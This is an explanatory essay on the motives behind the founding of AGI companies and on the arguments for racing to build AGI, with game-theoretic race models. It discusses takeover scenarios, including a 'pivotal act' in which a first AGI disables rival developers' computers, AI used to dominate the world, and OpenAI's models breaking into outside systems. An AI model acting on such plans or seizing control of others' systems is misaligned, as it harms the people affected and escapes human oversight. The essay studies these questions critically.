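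Ilya Sutskever resigned from OpenAI in May 2024. A month later he founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross, an investor, and Daniel Levy, who had also worked at OpenAI. They announced that safe superintelligence would be the company's only goal and only product, and that its business model would protect it from short-term commercial pressure. They also planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead.

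Sutskever has not called this a rebuke to OpenAI, though it can easily be read as one, because OpenAI by then had many products and was under a lot of commercial pressure. When he left, he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI under Altman and Brockman, the two men he had compiled the file on. Perhaps he was being polite, or had changed his mind. His distrust of OpenAI in 2023 is well documented, but we can only infer that it led him to found a rival.

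### Did they mean it?

Many people suspect that these founders talk about extinction because it is good for business. Alexander, whose essay against open AI reached Musk's inbox in 2016, addressed this suspicion in October 2026. He thinks several versions of it are clearly false. Some cynics think the companies are advertising how clever their products are, others that they want to distract the public from present harms such as plagiarism, and others that they hope for rules only large, well-connected firms could meet.

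One of his reasons is that experts with nothing to sell are just as worried. Grace and colleagues surveyed 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation, and over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told Canadian parliamentarians, in testimony recorded by openparliament.ca, that the idea of a corporate publicity stunt is demonstrably false because the concerns go back decades, though he allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product. This evidence shows that the companies didn't invent the fear, but it doesn't explain why any particular founder decided to build AI.

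Alexander's other main argument is that the founders were giving the same warnings before they had companies to promote. The evidence is strongest for Amodei, who was discussing the risk with Yudkowsky in 2013, when he had no job in technology and OpenAI didn't exist. Legg gave his warning in his thesis, also before he had a company to promote. Musk's warnings began more than a year before OpenAI was founded, though he had already invested in DeepMind.

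Altman's motives are the hardest to judge. His blog post came ten months before OpenAI's launch and only three before his email to Musk, who was the best-known worrier about AI in the business and one of its richest men. Someone who wanted Musk's money and blessing would have had good reason to sound frightened of AI and of Google. But Altman may just as well have read the books that everyone around him was reading in 2015 and been persuaded, as Musk was. It is impossible to tell from the emails, because whenever Altman expressed the fear to Musk, he was also writing to a possible backer.

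A founder's early warnings about AI can show that he was afraid, but not that fear was his strongest motive, because a frightened person and an ambitious one would both found an AGI company. Decisions where fear and ambition would lead to different choices are better evidence of which motive was stronger.

If Musk feared one man controlling AGI, that fear doesn't seem to have extended to himself. In 2017, OpenAI's founders were discussing whether to set up a for-profit company to raise the money they needed, and Musk wanted control of it. On September 20 Sutskever wrote to him, "You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship." Sutskever said that he and Brockman shared that concern, and so it was a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to. The email is listed by Internal Tech Emails, a newsletter that publishes documents from court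 cases. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* recounts that in early 2018 Musk proposed to take control either through a majority stake or by making OpenAI part of Tesla, his car company, and his co-founders refused.

Sutskever's email also asked Altman whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it connected to his political goals. Colleagues who had worked with Altman for two years and shared his stated fears couldn't tell what his main motivation was.

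Altman has described motives that have little to do with preventing a catastrophe. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* collects his remarks about merging with machines, which he called "probably our best-case scenario" in 2017. When asked about having his brain uploaded to a computer, he said he'd love that, and he later joined the waiting list of a start-up that hopes to preserve brains for uploading. Truthdig interprets this as a wish for humanity to disappear. That is uncharitable, since Altman presents the merger as a way to avoid a war between humans and AI. But his hope of living on as software gives him a reason to want AGI built whether or not Google is building it.

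In private notes from 2017, which came out through Musk's lawsuit, Brockman asked what would take him to $1 billion. OpenAI says that Musk has quoted the notes out of context. Anthropic went public in November 2026 and warned investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The market valued the company at about $1.76 trillion by the end of the first day's trading, Nolan reports, though the figure later slipped towards $1 trillion. Nobody in 2013 could have planned on such a valuation. It doesn't show that Amodei was insincere then, but it means he would now have to give up far more to stop.

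Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* offers a less cynical criticism. It argues that the industry has spent years promoting a myth of brilliant men whose creations no one else can understand, and has done it so successfully that the industry now seems to believe the myth itself. If so, the founders are sincere but wrong, both about the danger and about being the right people to face it. Alexander's evidence about dates is irrelevant to this criticism, but his survey has some bearing on it, because the myth would also have to have fooled many academics.

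### The case that didn't decide

For a while, Musk's lawsuit seemed as if it might produce an official answer about OpenAI's motives. He sued in 2024. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), he complained that he had put $38 million into a venture for the good of humanity and that Altman and Brockman had turned to making money behind his back. He wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal, and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring that had turned OpenAI's for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation.

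According to PBS (2026), the other founders said Musk had known their plans all along. An email that OpenAI has published is evidence that he was never attached to the non-profit form. In November 2015, a few weeks before the launch, he wrote that the structure didn't "seem optimal" and that an ordinary company with a parallel non-profit would probably be better. OpenAI's lawyers also argued that xAI had made Musk a competitor, which was true, and that he had every incentive to harm OpenAI. Outside the courthouse, their lead lawyer made the self-serving accusation that the suit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*.

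On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony in Oakland, California, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. The limit was three years for the claim that OpenAI had broken a charitable trust and two for the claim that its leaders had unjustly enriched themselves. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict the same day and said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it, Michigan Public (2026) reported. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the jurors did not have to answer any other questions on the verdict form if they found the claims too late, so they never said whether OpenAI had abandoned its founding purpose.

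Musk promised to appeal, but the judge had split the case in two, and a party normally can't appeal until both parts are over. In the second part, Musk and xAI claim that OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest partner, used exclusive deals to shut out rivals, and OpenAI has counterclaims. Musk asked on May 19 for a separate final judgment on the first part. According to the Mondaq commentary, which follows the court's filings up to August 10, the judge had not granted one, Musk had not filed a notice of appeal, and a mediator she appointed in July was trying to settle the entire dispute. Reports that the feud had reached the appeals court were about a different case, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets.

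In late November, Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) described the Oakland case as closed, but according to the fuller account only the charity claims were. It also reported that another lawsuit, in which Musk's companies accuse OpenAI of monopolising chatbots, would go to trial in Texas on March 15, 2027. As of late 2026, no court had ruled on whether OpenAI's founders had kept to their stated mission, and the remaining claims were about market share.

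### What the chain can prove

OpenAI's founders pointed to Google and DeepMind as the developers to fear. Anthropic's pointed to OpenAI, and Musk in 2023 pointed to both OpenAI and Google. The link is weaker for Safe Superintelligence, because Sutskever never publicly made such an accusation. Even so, the record is striking for an argument that is supposed to end with AGI in safe hands. Each new company was meant to be the careful one, but it wasn't careful enough for the next group of worried people, several of whom had helped build it. The reasoning gives no obvious point at which people should stop founding new companies, since there will always be an existing developer to distrust.

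People outside the companies who feared AI did little to stop this. *What just happened?*, an essay on the AI safety community, describes the community as deeply reluctant to criticise AGI companies until recently, and cites Alexander's essay on OpenAI as one of very few public objections before ChatGPT was released in late 2022. Some of the community's best-known donors had also invested in the companies.

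The record doesn't support the conclusion, which a critic might draw, that fear of AI gave the world five AGI companies when it could have had none. A founder who names a rival as his reason may have had others, and might have started a company anyway. Google had set up its own deep-learning team, Google Brain, by 2011, three years before it bought DeepMind, so it would still have been working on AI without DeepMind. The seven people who left to found Anthropic would have kept working somewhere, quite possibly at OpenAI, and might have made OpenAI safer or only sped it up. The founders' reasons therefore can't establish whether the world would be in less danger without these companies.

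## What are the arguments for building it yourself?

A founder can have mixed motives and still be right, so the builders' arguments are worth judging separately from their motives. Five arguments recur in what AI companies and their leaders have written. Some rest on conflicting premises, so accepting one argument can mean rejecting another.

### Someone else will build it anyway

The replacement argument is that abstaining changes little because someone else would build the same thing. Altman made a bare version of it in a 2015 email to Musk. Anthropic, which calls its own version a "calculated bet", argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, safety-focused companies should be at the frontier rather than leave it to developers who care less about safety. kouteiheika, a commenter on the technology forum Hacker News, quoted that passage to mock it, asking what could be safer than helping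 the US Defense Department kill people.

To accept the bet, a person has to believe that AGI will arrive at about the same time whether or not they take part, that whoever took their place would be more careless, and that they could use a position at the frontier to lower the risk. The belief about timing matters most, because a careful developer who brings AGI forward by five years leaves everyone working on safety with five fewer years.

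Amodei has made the claim about timing as strongly as anyone. In his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he describes humanity as entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable", as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. His reason, as Quartz summarised it, is that the prize is so valuable that nobody in the race can be trusted to slow down. Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology* quotes his conclusion that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, is "fundamentally untenable". Amodei saw a way to slow it only slightly, and Mowshowitz complained that Amodei hadn't even proposed building the capacity to slow down later.

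Somebody will probably build AGI eventually, if it is possible. But the replacement argument holds only if AGI would arrive about as soon without the careful developer.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), an early statement of the company's strategy, gives evidence for rapid progress. The computing power used to train the largest models had been growing tenfold each year. Research on "scaling laws" had shown that models improve predictably with more computing power and data, and training one still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope, so spending had plenty of room to grow. Anthropic said it might prefer a transition that took centuries, but had to prepare for the future it expected. Some of the people predicting rapid progress had also helped produce it. The essay mentions that several of Anthropic's future founders had worked out scaling laws in 2019, and that their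 team then led the training of GPT-3, which Anthropic calls arguably the first modern large language model.

Some critics conclude that AGI was never inevitable on this schedule. They argue that progress came mostly from a few companies led by believers, who set out to build AGI when the subject was close to taboo and investors weren't asking for it. Without those companies, they think, other firms would have sold ever larger chatbots and reached AGI indirectly, perhaps decades later. The early history fits this fairly well. In his email, which Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* prints at greater length, Altman estimated that his project could attract many of the top 50 or so people in the field. If he expected to hire that many of them, he couldn't also assume that the project would have no effect on when AGI arrived. But the critics have to assume that hardly anyone else would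 have noticed that larger models kept getting better, which is hard to believe once the results were public.

The critics' account has also become less true. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that a US government commission on China advised Congress in 2024 to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and that the government's later AI plan had "Winning the Race" in its title. Closing a few companies would no longer get rid of the belief. The replacement argument may well have been false when Altman used it in 2015 and be much closer to true now, partly because people acted on it. Builders can fairly reply that they have to make decisions in the world as it is, but that doesn't justify the earlier decisions that helped make it this way.

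### Is it inevitable, or have they failed to agree?

In July 2026, after OpenAI's models had broken into outside systems, Altman said that developers might have to pace their work to give society time to adapt. Axios reported the remark in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use illustrative scores to show why this dilemma makes holding back difficult. They write mainly about countries, but the structure fits companies too. If both sides hold back, each scores 3. If both race, each scores 2. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 2 instead of 3.

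Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this argument omits most of the danger of racing, which falls on the winner as well. Suppose, for illustration, that the danger cuts the score for racing alone from 4 to 2, and the score for racing together from 2 to 1. Each side then does best to hold back if the other does, and to race only if the other races. To hold back, each must trust the other to do the same, and inspections and agreements can increase that trust.

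Anthropic's more recent position looks like the second game. In June 2026, its *When AI builds itself* warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. But it said that slowing down would probably be good if it could be done effectively, and that Anthropic expected to slow or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. In the original game, Anthropic would race even if the others slowed down. The company thought verification would be very difficult, because training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and the world took decades to build the inspection systems it uses for other weapons.

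Anthropic thinks a company that stopped alone would change who was in front and achieve much less than a joint pause. In February, the company had dropped a promise not to train models unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. According to Fortune (2026), Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said at the time that the company felt stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone". Used this way, the replacement argument gives a company a reason never to leave the race, as well as a reason to enter it.

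Scientific American points out that no treaty obliges companies or governments to accept the same limits, so a single company's fear of being overtaken is reasonable. But Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* quotes a July letter in which 1,224 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of AI development. Their request suggests that they think a slowdown is possible. The problem they describe is a failure to agree, which the companies have some power to address.

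### You can only study it up close

Anthropic argued in 2023 that useful safety research needs frontier models, which gives someone who expects AGI anyway a reason to help build it rather than leave that to others and work only on safety. Some of the worst problems might appear only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods work only on large models, including Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a set of written principles. Researchers also need to see how their methods hold up as models grow. If large models are very dangerous, Anthropic expected that only work on large models could produce convincing evidence of it.

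Even if all of this is true, it doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to build a model. The argument depends mostly on a further premise, which Anthropic stated in a footnote. Outsiders usually use a model through an API, a service that takes in text and returns the model's reply. Anthropic said this isn't enough for research that retrains a model or examines its inner workings, and that such research requires developing AI systems internally.

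That last step overlooks some alternatives. A developer could let outside researchers work directly on its model using the developer's own secure computers, and a government could make this a condition of selling the model. Anyone can already retrain openly available models, as Esvelt did, though these are usually less capable than the best private ones. Anthropic said in 2023 that it planned to let an independent organisation evaluate its models. By 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had measured how long one of Anthropic's models could work on its own.

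The builders can reply that researchers who rely on another company's models work on that company's terms. The company can refuse access, or withdraw it from a researcher with embarrassing findings, and it decides what to train next. Outside researchers also can't make sure that the company uses their work, which was another reason Anthropic gave for having its own organisation. These are real drawbacks, but building a frontier company has drawbacks too. OpenAI says it realised in early 2017 that building AGI would cost billions of dollars a year. Its non-profit raised, in total, less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. A safety group that wants its own frontier models therefore needs investors or customers, who will want products. Anthropic trained its first Claude model in spring 2022 and at first kept it for safety research, but began deploying it once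 publicly available systems had come closer to its capabilities.

An experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026 supports both sides. It tested whether a weaker AI model could reliably supervise a stronger one, as people may one day have to do. The researchers measured how well the weak supervisor did by itself and how well the strong model did when trained on correct answers, then tried to close the gap. Two people closed about 23% of it in a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 worth of computing power. So more capable models can speed up safety research, which is a reason to want them. But an outside group might have been able to run much of this study by renting access to models. The case for being inside a company is stronger for the next step, which is to find out why the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

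Access is also worth much less if bad news wouldn't change what the builder does. In 2023 Anthropic considered that making advanced AI safe might be easy, take a great effort, or be essentially impossible. In the last case, the company's job would be to prove the danger and warn others. Because that case might look like the easy one until very powerful systems existed, Anthropic said it should assume that safety might be impossible until it had enough evidence otherwise. Amodei wrote in a 2026 essay that much more significant action would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today".

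Harlan Stewart, whom Mowshowitz quotes, accused Amodei of reversing the burden of proof. That slightly overstates the contrast, because the earlier passage described the company's own working assumption and the later one seems to be about rules for everybody. But a researcher who wants to learn whether alignment is possible by working at a frontier company should ask before joining what result would make the company stop.

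### A leader can change the others

A company at the frontier may be able to make its rivals more careful, which is the hope behind a race to the top. It can publish safety methods for them to copy, or show that customers will pay for a safer product. Lawmakers who would ignore a worried outsider may also listen to it. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei gave the example of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to understand what goes on inside a model, which a team at Anthropic had worked on from the beginning. He said the work had no commercial value for about four years, but the company published all of it so that others could benefit.

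A company's example can reduce the danger only if the company is successful enough for rivals to notice and they copy its precautions as well as its products. Above all, its example has to change how rivals behave more than competing with them changes how the company behaves.

Success would mean that a rival accepted a costly precaution it would otherwise have refused, or that a government passed a useful law it would not have passed without the company's support. Imitation alone is weaker evidence. Amodei says other companies have adopted aspects of Constitutional AI, but Anthropic acknowledges that such techniques are often commercially valuable, so rivals may have wanted them anyway. Interpretability was a better test while it made no money, because rivals had less commercial reason to copy it.

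Andy Matuschak, a software researcher, found the 2023 essay unpersuasive on this point. In *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, he complains that the company didn't discuss anyone's incentives, although its founders, funders and employees would all have enormous ones to speed up. He also couldn't find an explanation of why other companies would pay attention to its safety work. The essay does say that worries about acceleration affect how the company hires, governs itself and releases models, but these are intentions, and Matuschak was asking what would make the company keep to them.

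A builder can reply that every company faces this pressure, and that one which cares about safety will at least resist it for longer. That may be true, but Anthropic's revised policy of February 2026 commits it to matching its rivals' safety efforts, according to Fortune. This lets its rivals set its minimum standard, which is nearly the opposite of the original hope.

A company can also use its influence over the law either to weaken rules or to strengthen them. Mowshowitz says that Anthropic has used the argument for narrowly targeted rules to oppose some that were already narrow, including SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. More recently the companies have been asking for restraint. Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone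 to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that by September 2026 AI leaders were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain the whole field. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who has taken in the stakes. If leading the field gives a company power over the rules, requests like these should get results.

### Use the first safe AGI to stop the rest

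One careful company can't make AGI permanently safe by building it first, because a careless one may build another a year later. The most ambitious plan is to use the first aligned AGI to prevent dangerous AGI elsewhere. People in AI safety call this a pivotal act. It might be fairly peaceful, such as setting up defences that only shut down hostile AI, or it might involve disabling other developers' computers.

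Companies rarely say that they intend this. In public, their leaders defend a version of the argument about countries instead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that Altman and Amodei have both said a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. In Semafor's summary, Amodei thinks democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe.

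The plan works only if one developer gets well ahead, its AGI is aligned, the lead gives the developer the power to stop everyone else, and its owners don't use that power for anything worse. Everything else depends on the AGI being aligned, which is easy to forget in a long discussion of the politics.

Alignment would have to meet an unusually high standard here. Behaving well in tests wouldn't be enough, because the model's owners would be giving it power over other people's computers, or even weapons, in a situation nobody could rehearse. Karnofsky's objection to betting everything on an untested theory applies fully. Even perfect alignment would only make the system do what its owners wanted. In his January essay, Amodei imagines 50 million people in a data centre, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. One of the dangers he lists is that a dictator or a rogue company could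 use them to dominate the world.

AGI's owners would look threatening to other governments even if they only wanted to prevent a catastrophe. Those governments couldn't check the owners' intentions, and the plan is to deny them a technology that might decide who rules. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if countries believe AGI would let its owner dominate everyone else, they have a reason to go to war before an adversary gets it. The danger is greatest when the adversary can't credibly promise not to use AGI that way. Announcing the plan could therefore provoke an attack, and hiding it would destroy the trust that any agreement needs.

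The natural reply is to let other governments supervise the project and agree in advance on what the AGI may do. That would make the plan less frightening. But governments that could agree to share and inspect such a powerful machine could probably also agree to slow down, and a premise of the replacement argument is that they can't.

The two arguments also depend on different assumptions about rivals. Abstaining changes little only if capable competitors are close behind, while a pivotal act requires them to be too far behind to interfere. Defenders of the plan can answer that once AI systems do most AI research, a small lead could grow very quickly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that even then winning would bring complete domination. Anthropic's experience gives their doubt some support. When Claude began writing much more of the company's code, review became the new bottleneck because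 people couldn't keep up. Disarming every other AGI project would involve many steps slower than reviewing code.

### Waiting costs lives too

AGI might cure diseases, slow ageing and help prevent pandemics or wars. If so, delaying it will lead to deaths it could have prevented. Amodei expects powerful AI to compress a century of scientific and economic progress into a decade. Mowshowitz thinks the present course is likely to kill everyone, but he still accepts that there is something to gain from AGI, since everyone now alive will die without it.

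The argument assumes that AGI would bring these benefits soon after it arrived, and that waiting wouldn't make it much safer. Its conclusion depends most on whose lives count. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.7% of everyone alive. Even if AGI would have saved them all, which is a very generous assumption, someone who cares only about people now living should accept a year's delay if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points. If that chance is 10%, the delay has to reduce it by about a fourteenth, which seems a modest requirement. A ten-year delay would have to remove most of it. By this estimate, short delays are fairly easy to justify, but long ones are hard to justify unless the chance of extinction is well above 10%.

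The result changes if future people count equally. Suppose humanity could otherwise last a million years. A year's delay then loses about a millionth of what is at stake, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about one in a million. People who take this view can argue for speed only by pointing to other existential risks. If war and disease together had a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending humanity each year, and AGI would remove that risk, then each year of delay would have to lower the risk from AI by more than one in a thousand. But AGI may increase those same risks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that a race to build it would make nuclear war more likely, and Nielsen's worry about engineered viruses applies here too.

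A few utilitarians, who judge actions by the total well-being they produce, object that human extinction wouldn't necessarily destroy the future's value. If the AI systems that replaced us had lives as good as ours, they say, the main losers would be the people alive at the time, and the calculation would go back to weighing those people's interests. This argument depends on many unknowns, including whether such systems would feel anything.

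A more practical objection is that the benefits may come slowly even if AGI comes fast. Anthropic admits that even a more intelligent system couldn't learn what a drug does over decades of use without waiting for those decades. It also expects major changes even if AI stopped improving today. In the first weeks of one project, its Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious weaknesses in important software. A pause on new frontier models would leave the existing ones in use, along with specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which was already speeding up biology in 2023. The reply is that even if the benefits come slowly, more people will miss them if they start later. This applies only to benefits that require AGI, and nobody knows how large those are.

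Even at its strongest, this argument is only a reason for somebody to build AGI. It gives a worried person a reason to join in only if they would make AGI arrive sooner, and according to the replacement argument they wouldn't. Nobody can consistently claim both that their company makes no difference to when AGI arrives and that it is saving people who would have died waiting for it.

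## Does one more careful developer make a race safer?

A careful company that joins the race to AGI may finish ahead of a more dangerous one, but it may also make everyone hurry. Four numbers are enough to compare these effects. Let r be the chance of catastrophe if a rival finishes first, and s the chance if the careful company does. Let q be the careful company's chance of finishing first, and d the risk that its entry adds, whoever wins, by speeding up the race.

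If the entrant stays out, the total risk is r. If it enters, the total is qs + (1 − q)r + d. Entry therefore lowers the risk only if q(r − s) is greater than d.

Suppose, for illustration, that r is 30%, s is 20% and q is 25%. The entrant is ten percentage points safer than its rival, but this helps only if it wins, which has a 25% chance, so the gain is 2.5 points. The test is harder to pass than it looks because a faster race adds risk no matter who wins. If it adds one point, the total risk falls from 30% to 28.5%. If it adds four, the total rises to 31.5%.

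Suppose the faster race adds 1.5 points of risk. The entrant calculates that it is removing one point on balance, which is correct if s is 20%. If s is 24%, entry changes nothing, and if it is 27%, entry raises the total by 0.75 points. Nobody knows how to measure s, so an error of four points is easy to make, and founders have reasons to err in their own favour. Overestimating the rival's danger has the same effect, since only the difference between r and s matters.

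The entrant can also try to raise q. If it had an even chance of winning, the gain would be five points instead of 2.5. But improving its chances takes money, talent and speed, which also raise d. r can also depend on the entrant. The people who left OpenAI to found Anthropic had cared about safety there, and if OpenAI became less careful without them, that should count against the gain too.

Nobody can observe d directly, because that would require rerunning history without the entrant. The record of AI progress offers some clues about the size of d. Game theory also helps, by working out how much care competitors would take if each did what was best for itself.

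### Skill, safety and speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A team can therefore make up for mediocre skill by taking fewer precautions. Skimping on safety gains little when µ is large, because skill then mostly decides the race, but it can let a team beat a much more skilled one when µ is small.

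The winner's safety level is its chance of success, so a winner with a level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

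Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. Real teams might reach it gradually, each cutting its precautions in response to the others until none would gain by cutting further.

In the simplest case, no team knows anybody's skill, including its own. Researchers in 2013 were in a similar position, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be. Suppose a team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount. Its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth its safety level times e. But it also runs slightly more risk in the races it would have won anyway, which are one in n if there are n equal teams. The two effects balance when the safety level is µ/(en). If µ is at least en, every team chooses complete safety.

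With µ and e both at 1, two teams each choose a safety level of a half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams the level falls to a fifth and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

If each team knows only its own skill, the less skilled teams take more risks, because they need to. If everyone knows everyone's skill, the best team always wins, and it takes as much care as its lead allows. Its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With µ at 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

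| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Three teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Three teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 50% | 19% | 25% |
| Everybody's skill | 42% | 53% | 23% | 32% |

Hostility between teams never makes the race safer, and the race is always safest when no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know only their own skill or to know everyone's depends on the model's parameters. With µ at 1 and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 56% for two teams that know only their own skill and 42% for two that also know each other's.

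Adding a team never lowers the risk if teams know every team's skill or no team's. It can lower the risk if each team knows only its own skill, because then only unskilled teams cut corners, and the winner is less likely to be unskilled when there are more teams. With e at 0.5 and µ at 6, the risk is 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five. But extra teams help only where the risk is already low. With the same e, five teams are safer than two only once µ passes about 3.8, where the risk is about 5% with either number of teams.

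These teams have the same values and options and differ only in luck, so none of them is the careful entrant of the entry test. A team with no rivals would choose complete safety because it would gain nothing by skimping, so the model doesn't include the lone careless developer whom worried founders say they are trying to beat. The model also leaves out time, so an extra team doesn't make AI arrive sooner and all the added danger comes from skimping. If entry also leaves less time for safety research, d is larger still.

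Even so, the case where every team's skill is public suggests that a newcomer of any character can do harm without ever building a dangerous AI, because finishing a close second makes the leader careless. The amount of harm depends on the newcomer's enmity. The paper gives every team the same enmity, e, but the second team's e is the one that matters, because the leader is responding to how far that team would go to overtake it. A newcomer that would be content to see the leader succeed puts no pressure on the leader, provided the leader knows this.

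By this measure, Musk in 2016 had a very high e. He feared that DeepMind would end up in charge, so in his view even a DeepMind AGI that worked perfectly would have been a terrible outcome. Anthropic's founders complained that OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and that nobody should trust them with so much power, but only the second complaint raises e.

Armstrong and colleagues recommended building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge. They thought splitting a team would help only in very specific situations, and only if each half forgot how capable the other was. Anthropic's founders knew a great deal about OpenAI when they left, so their split doesn't seem to meet that condition.

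### A danger that doesn't slow the race

The finance researcher Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the danger of AGI killing everyone may not make developers hesitate. His model has two players, whom he thinks of mainly as the United States and China. Each can deploy an AGI worth V at a cost of I. The AGI is aligned with probability p, in which case, in the simplest version, whoever deploys first takes the whole prize. If it is misaligned, both players suffer a catastrophe and each loses D. Waiting raises p because it leaves more time for safety research, but it also risks letting the other player deploy first.

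Deploying first is worth pV − (1 − p)D − I. Coming second is worth −(1 − p)D, because the loser gets no prize but still suffers any catastrophe. The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both cases, so going first is better whenever V is above I/p, however large D is. But deploying has a positive expected value only when V is above (I + (1 − p)D)/p. Tan calls the values of V between these two thresholds the "suicide region", because there it is rational to deploy first even though deploying has a negative expected value.

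Suppose, again for illustration, that V is 25, I is 10, D is 100 and p is 80%. Deploying first is worth −10 and coming second is worth −20, so each player tries to be first, though both would be better off with no AGI, which is worth zero. They will race for any V above 12.5, but deploying isn't better than having no AGI until V passes 37.5. Doubling D raises the second threshold to 62.5 and leaves the first unchanged. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the range of V over which the players race even though both would be better off without AGI, but it doesn't make them any keener to race.

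Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that holds its fire in a standoff survives, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive, whereas holding back in his AGI race protects nobody.

That depends on what a player expects to happen if it waits. Tan has each player compare deploying now with letting the other deploy now, at the same p, and defends this assumption on the grounds that the race is already under way. If waiting might instead mean that nobody deploys for another year, the catastrophe no longer cancels out of the comparison, because the delay gives safety research time to raise p. Tan also discusses a model from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which the players choose before the race begins. Using that model, Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon found that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misalignment exceeds the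 advantage of going first. The two models differ mainly on whether anybody can still choose to hold back, which is also what people dispute when they argue over the replacement argument.

Tan next considers a player that believes it is the safer of the two. This belief gives it an extra reason to go first, which he calls the saviour premium. The premium is D multiplied by the difference between the player's own chance of alignment and its rival's (r − s in the entry test). If the player puts its own chance at 80% and its rival's at 70%, and D is 100, the premium is 10, which covers the cost of deployment. The player would then rather deploy an AGI worth almost nothing than let its rival go first. Doubling D doubles the premium, so a player that fears catastrophe more has more reason to hurry.

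This describes well how fear can turn into haste, but the haste isn't necessarily a mistake. If the player is right about both numbers and the rival is about to deploy, going first lowers the risk by ten percentage points. Tan calls the situation a trap, which is fair if the player is wrong about its own safety or if hurrying lowers its own 80%. It is also fair if both players think they are the safer one, since at most one of them can be right. Each then rushes to deploy before the other and gives up safety research it would otherwise have done. Tan equates this with the unilateralist's curse, though that argument doesn't require a race.

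Tan also predicts that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", won't slow the race by itself, because it changes only what the players believe about D. The summer of 2026 offers some evidence against this, since Altman and many employees of frontier companies talked of pacing development after OpenAI's models broke into outside systems. But that talk doesn't show that anyone slowed down. Tan allows that a shock can slow the race if it is severe enough to make governments change the payoffs.

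Governments could do this by requiring a large deposit from any developer about to deploy AGI, and keeping it if the developer went ahead without an independent safety certificate. Completely removing the incentive to rush would require a deposit of 2D, which Tan admits nobody could pay if D is the end of the world, but a smaller one would still help. Governments could also guarantee the loser a share of the prize. In the example with D at 100, a 40% share would keep both players from deploying until AGI was worth the risk to the two of them together. A careful developer could promise such a share on its own, but this would achieve less. It would raise the V at which its rival starts to race from 12.5 to about 21, and only if the rival believed the promise.

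Tan wants players to be able to monitor each other, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge usually makes things worse. But in both models, a leader has room to be careful if it knows that its rivals are far behind, and not if it knows that they are close. Tan expects monitoring to calm most of the race but set off a sprint at the end, when the second-place player sees that the leader is about to deploy.

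### When the racers are countries

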